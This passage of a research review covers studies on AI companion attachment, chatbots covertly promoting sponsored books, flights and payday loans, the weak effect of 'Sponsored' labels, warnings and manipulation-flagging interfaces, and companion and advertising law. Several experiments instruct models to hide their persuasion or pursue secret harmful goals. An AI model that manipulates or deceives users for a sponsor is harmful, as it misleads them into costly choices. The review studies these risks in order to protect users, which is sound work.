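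In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They found both equally helpful throughout. Attachment, however, grew. People with a warm version felt six points sadder about parting from it and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

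Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. The researchers estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters rather than politics. Four weeks with a warm version made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or social lives.

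Given these results, the kind of chatbot a company builds may depend on what it measures. Kirk and colleagues point out that a company that trains on first impressions will overestimate how much people want a friend. A company that measured satisfaction after a month would have less reason to build the warm version, but one that measured return visits might still choose it, because people can keep returning to something they enjoy less. The trial can't confirm that people would keep returning unprompted, because participants had agreed to a schedule of daily conversations. Their attachment was also modest, and much of its rise came in the final week, when they knew they were about to lose the chatbot.

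Attachment peaked with a moderately friendly version of the chatbot, and the friendliest version put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that the typical 2025 release was already a little over halfway from neutral to that moderate level of friendliness.

Other evidence is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. However, the study did not assign people to use a companion, and most of the original group did not take part in the follow-up. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial,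 the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

A chatbot may also affect people's social lives without making any emotional appeal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the others for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the experiment among the 442 who answered a final survey.

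Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had started asking friends and colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, and their general mood did not improve. If the effect is real, though, an honest and useful assistant can make people a little lonelier just by being convenient, and manipulation would not explain all the loneliness that critics find among heavy users.

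### What companion app laws require

Legislators have so far focused mainly on requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to do this at the start of a conversation and every three hours during it. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

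California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one, and to publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know are children that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from these children. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

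The break reminder is the only part of either law that deals with time spent, and an app could comply with it and still answer every goodbye with "You're leaving already?" An early version of California's SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before the final vote.

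The rules that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 go well beyond disclosure. They would forbid providers from harming users through emotional manipulation, and from designing a service to replace people's social contacts or make them dependent. After two hours of continuous use, the app would have to remind the user to pause. One article covers almost the same situation that De Freitas and colleagues studied, in which a user says goodbye. A companion service would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing certain words.

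De Freitas and colleagues suggest that existing law may already cover the tactics. They think the tactics match the dark patterns, or design tricks that undermine consumers' choices, described in a 2022 US Federal Trade Commission staff report. They also think the tactics fit the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, but this is doubtful for a single clingy goodbye because the Act requires significant harm.

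A rule about how chatbots respond to goodbyes would be easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation. A regulator could send an app 200 farewells and read the replies, without having to prove what anyone at the company intended or how the model was trained. But the rule would not cover the flattery that makes users reluctant to leave, which is spread through the whole conversation and which many users rate highly.

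## Whether people notice paid persuasion and whether labels protect them

Users can easily spot a clingy goodbye, but they are much less likely to notice when a chatbot describes one novel a little more warmly than another because somebody paid for it to do so. The argument that open commercial persuasion is acceptable depends on users noticing it, usually with the help of a label.

If labels don't work, the principle behind that defence may still be right, but a company could no longer claim to satisfy it just by printing "Sponsored" beside a recommendation.

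### Two thousand readers choose a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest. No publisher had paid for sponsorship.

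One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the placement group, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion group, the researchers told it to steer people towards the sponsored books. In the labelled group, the chatbot used the same persuasion, but the researchers warned people beforehand that it would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In the concealed group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

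Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for participants who noticed nothing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
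| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between the first two groups is not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the others. ChatGPT's current advertisements, which OpenAI says it keeps apart from the answers, are closer to what the placement group saw. The experiment is mainly a warning about sponsored persuasion, in which the answer itself promotes the product.

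Most people in the persuasion group did not suspect steering. The 22% who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. In the search group, about 12% reported steering, but they identified the sponsored books hardly better than chance. People can therefore be suspicious without being able to tell what is sponsored. In January, shortly before OpenAI began testing advertisements, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) described "rampant speculation" among users who believed they were already seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's replies.

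### What the warning and label changed

The warning and label together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which slightly weakens the comparison. Labels may therefore have helped more than the headline result suggests, or they may not have helped at all.

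A reader who gave the sales talk no weight would have chosen a sponsored book about as often as the placement group did. Persuasion raised the rate 34.4 points above that group's, and the warning and label removed about a sixth of that increase. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, they removed 44%, which leaves more than half of the effect in place.

Only four in ten people in the labelled group reported any steering, although the labels were in front of them. Some may have answered no because they thought the question was about secret bias, and the researchers had announced the promotion openly. Their choices are harder to explain. The sponsored novels in this study were as good as the others, as a defender of labels could point out, but equal quality is no reason to prefer a sponsored novel to the four books beside it.

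To conceal its promotion, the chatbot had to tone down its pitch, and the share of people choosing a book with an imaginary sponsor fell by a third. That share was still twice what chance would produce, and very few people could say which books the chatbot had promoted. A company more worried about its reputation than about immediate sales might accept the lower sales to keep its promotion hidden.

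### How the chatbots sold the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the sales talk into eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage other books. Three language models then labelled 1,207 conversations, and the researchers counted a technique only when all three models agreed.

Almost every sponsored book in the persuasion group was described with superlatives, urging or emotional language that made it sound more appealing than its catalogue entry warranted. This was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. On the view that feelings should fit the facts, the resulting excitement is unjustified by definition. The chatbots relied mostly on enthusiasm, and none of the eleven techniques involves guilt, shame or loneliness. The category mixes emotional language with plain superlatives, so the study doesn't show exactly how much of the persuasion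 was emotional.

They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes (65 points more often), made impressive claims about the books' reception that the catalogue could not confirm (43 points), and cited their popularity (33 points). Demonstrably false praise was rare, at 3 points. They attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. They typically wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others.

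The caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices best, followed by the appeals to personal taste. Enthusiasm showed no detectable link with choices, probably because the chatbots used it nearly every time. These are only correlations, since the models chose their own techniques in response to each conversation, but they suggest that the contrast between one exciting book and four dull ones influenced readers. This may also help explain why the label had so little effect, since it marked the book the chatbot praised but not the faint praise of the other four.

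### Whether the readers lost anything

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Most took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, including 37.6% of the persuasion group and 30.3% of the placement group. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion, by 3 points in the placement group and by 1 point in the search group. About one in six people in the persuasion groups who had kept a book now gave it up, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group. The drop was as large in the labelled group as in the other persuasion groups, which suggests that people learned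 something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. Some may instead have given up the book simply because they disliked learning that they were in a study of manipulation.

Even after the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. If the steering had left people with books they did not want, more of them should have taken the money. The persuasion groups were also about as confident as the search group that the book suited them, and about as likely to say they would read it within a month.

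All of this supports the view that the steering was harmless to these readers, but the experiment left out the usual reasons paid recommendations do harm. The software picked sponsored books at random from among close matches to the reader's request. The catalogue was drawn from lists of popular titles, and the reader paid nothing. A real sponsor may be paying because its product is more expensive or harder to sell.

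A reader's decision to keep the book is also weak evidence that she lost nothing. It shows that she valued the book at more than a dollar, but not that she preferred it to the one she would have chosen without the sales talk. Even after reading the novel she took home, she knows the others mainly from descriptions that the chatbot had made dull, so she may not realize that she would have preferred one of them. In a real shop, writers whose publishers had not paid would also lose some sales.

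The low stakes also limit the result. In a pilot, almost everyone gave up the book for $2, so participants had little reason to resist. It might be harder for a chatbot to persuade someone choosing a pension. But a real advertiser could match its products to people's tastes instead of promoting them at random, and could try again the next day.

### Replies that people like better with advertisements in them

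In another experiment, researchers built chatbots that worked personalised product advertisements into their answers. Half the people who saw disclosed advertisements did not notice the advertising language, according to *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Tang and Shin, that Fast Company Middle East republished. The full research paper is *Ads that Talk Back* (2024).

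The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. Many participants still preferred the replies with advertisements and called those replies friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had entirely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. These are participants' own accounts of what influenced them, so they do not show how many would have bought anything.

These users preferred the covert advertising, which weakens the argument that competition will punish it. The book buyers also rated their experience with the chatbots above the search page, whether or not the chatbot was working for a sponsor. A company that tested sponsored replies by asking users how much they liked them could sincerely conclude that the replies were good for users.

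### Dearer flights and payday loans

In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models favoured a sponsor. Unlike the book experiment, it included a cost to the user. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, the only two of the original 23 that it retested. Each model played an assistant on a travel site with airline sponsors and had to advise someone flying to Mumbai. The traveller could pay $1,200 to $1,500 for a sponsored flight or $500 to $700 for an unsponsored one on a similar schedule.

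The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. The exact rates are uncertain, because the downloadable models' rate was 71% when a different language model classified the same replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the OpenAI models, recommended the sponsored flight to 10% to 15% of customers with $500 and around 90% of those with $200,000, but the size of the site's commission hardly affected its recommendations.

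When the user asked, in a sentence or two (about thirty tokens), for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. The sponsored flight was always more expensive, so asking for the cheapest nearly rules it out, although the paper's title credits the table. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced the downloadable models' rate to 2.4%.

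Customers can protect themselves by giving a chatbot their own criterion before it supplies one. This works well for flights, where price and schedule matter most. It would help less with finding a novel "a bit like the last one I loved", since there is no standard measure of that. Customers also have to know to state a criterion. When the site instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%.

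People in trouble are the least likely to set out such criteria. In another part of the same study, a user told an assistant about being in financial distress. The assistant had been instructed to promote sponsors that included payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other models in 958 out of 1,000. These counts come from a search for lenders' names and similar phrases, so they could include warnings, but a manual check suggested that few of the mentions were warnings. A comparison table would not have helped much, because the user needed to hear about alternatives to a loan.

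### Whether distrust protects people

People might still be safe if they gave less to a chatbot they distrusted. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the EU talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. There were eight versions of the chatbot, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

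The pessimistic versions left people in a lower mood, and people found them less trustworthy and less competent. Yet people tended to give these versions more money, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This difference in giving was small and borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the eight versions did not differ significantly overall.

Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy language can raise compliance by making people feel bad. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because participants gave about €0.52 more for each point higher they rated their mood. People who trusted the chatbot more also gave more. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a persuader can still get money from people after losing their trust.

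The choice between emotional and rational appeals made no significant difference to donations, but this was a weak test. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked with the pessimistic, rational versions recognised them as rational. Many participants in the rational group may therefore have received an emotional appeal too.

### A warning that worked

A short warning can work considerably better than the label did in the book experiment. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans in total. Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively.

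The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. This was roughly two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not move people's views very far even without the warning. Telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

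Politics may explain part of the difference from the book experiment, because most participants already had an opinion and the chatbot argued against it, whereas someone browsing for a novel has no opinion to defend. The warning's wording may also matter. The political warning described a method, selective presentation, that people could watch for throughout the conversation. It also describes quite well how the chatbots treated the unsponsored books. Nobody has yet reported testing that warning on shoppers, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

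Warnings may also weaken honest persuasion, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether theirs does. A student who has just read that chatbots may manipulate her could dismiss a chatbot tutor's truthful remark that she solved four of these six problems last week. A warning that people see every day may also lose its effect, like the safety announcement on a plane.

### Flagging tactics during the conversation

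A more elaborate approach is to point out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that highlights a manipulative phrase, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve. They tested it on 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret goal. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

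People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the interface, and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. The flags worked even though they began after the chatbot's third reply, when the manipulation had already started. Some of the difference may come from participants realising what the researchers hoped to see, since the interface repeatedly labelled the chatbot as manipulative.

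People confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often they disputed what it said or asked for something more concrete, and in about 40% of messages they carried on with the conversation. The interface lowered their opinion of the chatbot more than it lowered their intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues also worry that such a tool might reassure people enough to keep them talking to a system they would be better off leaving.

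The main obstacle to using the flags outside a laboratory is that they came from the chatbot's own plan for each tactic, which it made before writing and the interface displayed. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier's labels showed almost no agreement with theirs.

Even a better detector might flag an obvious trick that persuades nobody and miss a mild message that changes someone's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how much 1,035 people's beliefs changed during conversations with a chatbot, then applied earlier researchers' methods for detecting manipulation or deception. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14).

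Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict how far a person's belief would move, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The predictions' typical errors were still too large to rely on in any one conversation. For now, the company that arranges paid persuasion is best placed to flag it, because it knows what it has told the model to promote. It is unlikely to volunteer that information in the middle of a sale, so regulation would probably have to require it.

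### What American and European law requires

In the United States, the main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive practices. Under the commission's policy, an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about whether it is an advertisement. The commission's endorsement guides add that people who recommend a product should disclose any payment customers would not expect, in a way that is hard to miss and easy to understand. In 2023, its staff advised companies that generative AI output should clearly distinguish paid from unpaid content. A company whose chatbot secretly favoured a sponsor's hotel would therefore probably break existing law.

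The commission judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so a label that most people overlook may not be enough. Experiments like those on books and embedded advertisements could be used as evidence in a case about such a label. But once people understand that a recommendation is paid for, the law mostly requires that its factual claims be true and supported. Inventing a literary prize for the sponsored novel would be illegal, but describing that novel enthusiastically and the others flatly probably would not be.

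The European Union has similar rules on disclosure. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading if this is likely to affect what a consumer decides to buy. It also bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Whether a chatbot's reply counts as a search result is debatable, but the general rule would still apply. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must also show who paid for an advertisement and the main reasons why a user is seeing it, though it is less clear which chatbots count as platforms.

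European law goes somewhat further in restricting sales methods. The directive forbids aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. That could cover a companion app that exploits a lonely user's attachment to sell extras, even if the app clearly labels the sales pitch. The ban would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that only describes the cheaper flight with less enthusiasm.

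The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could narrow that gap. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and influencer marketing, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, companies only have to follow the existing rules. Salvi and colleagues suggest measures beyond labels, such as separating recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors read a chatbot's instructions, and limiting the techniques a shopping assistant may use.
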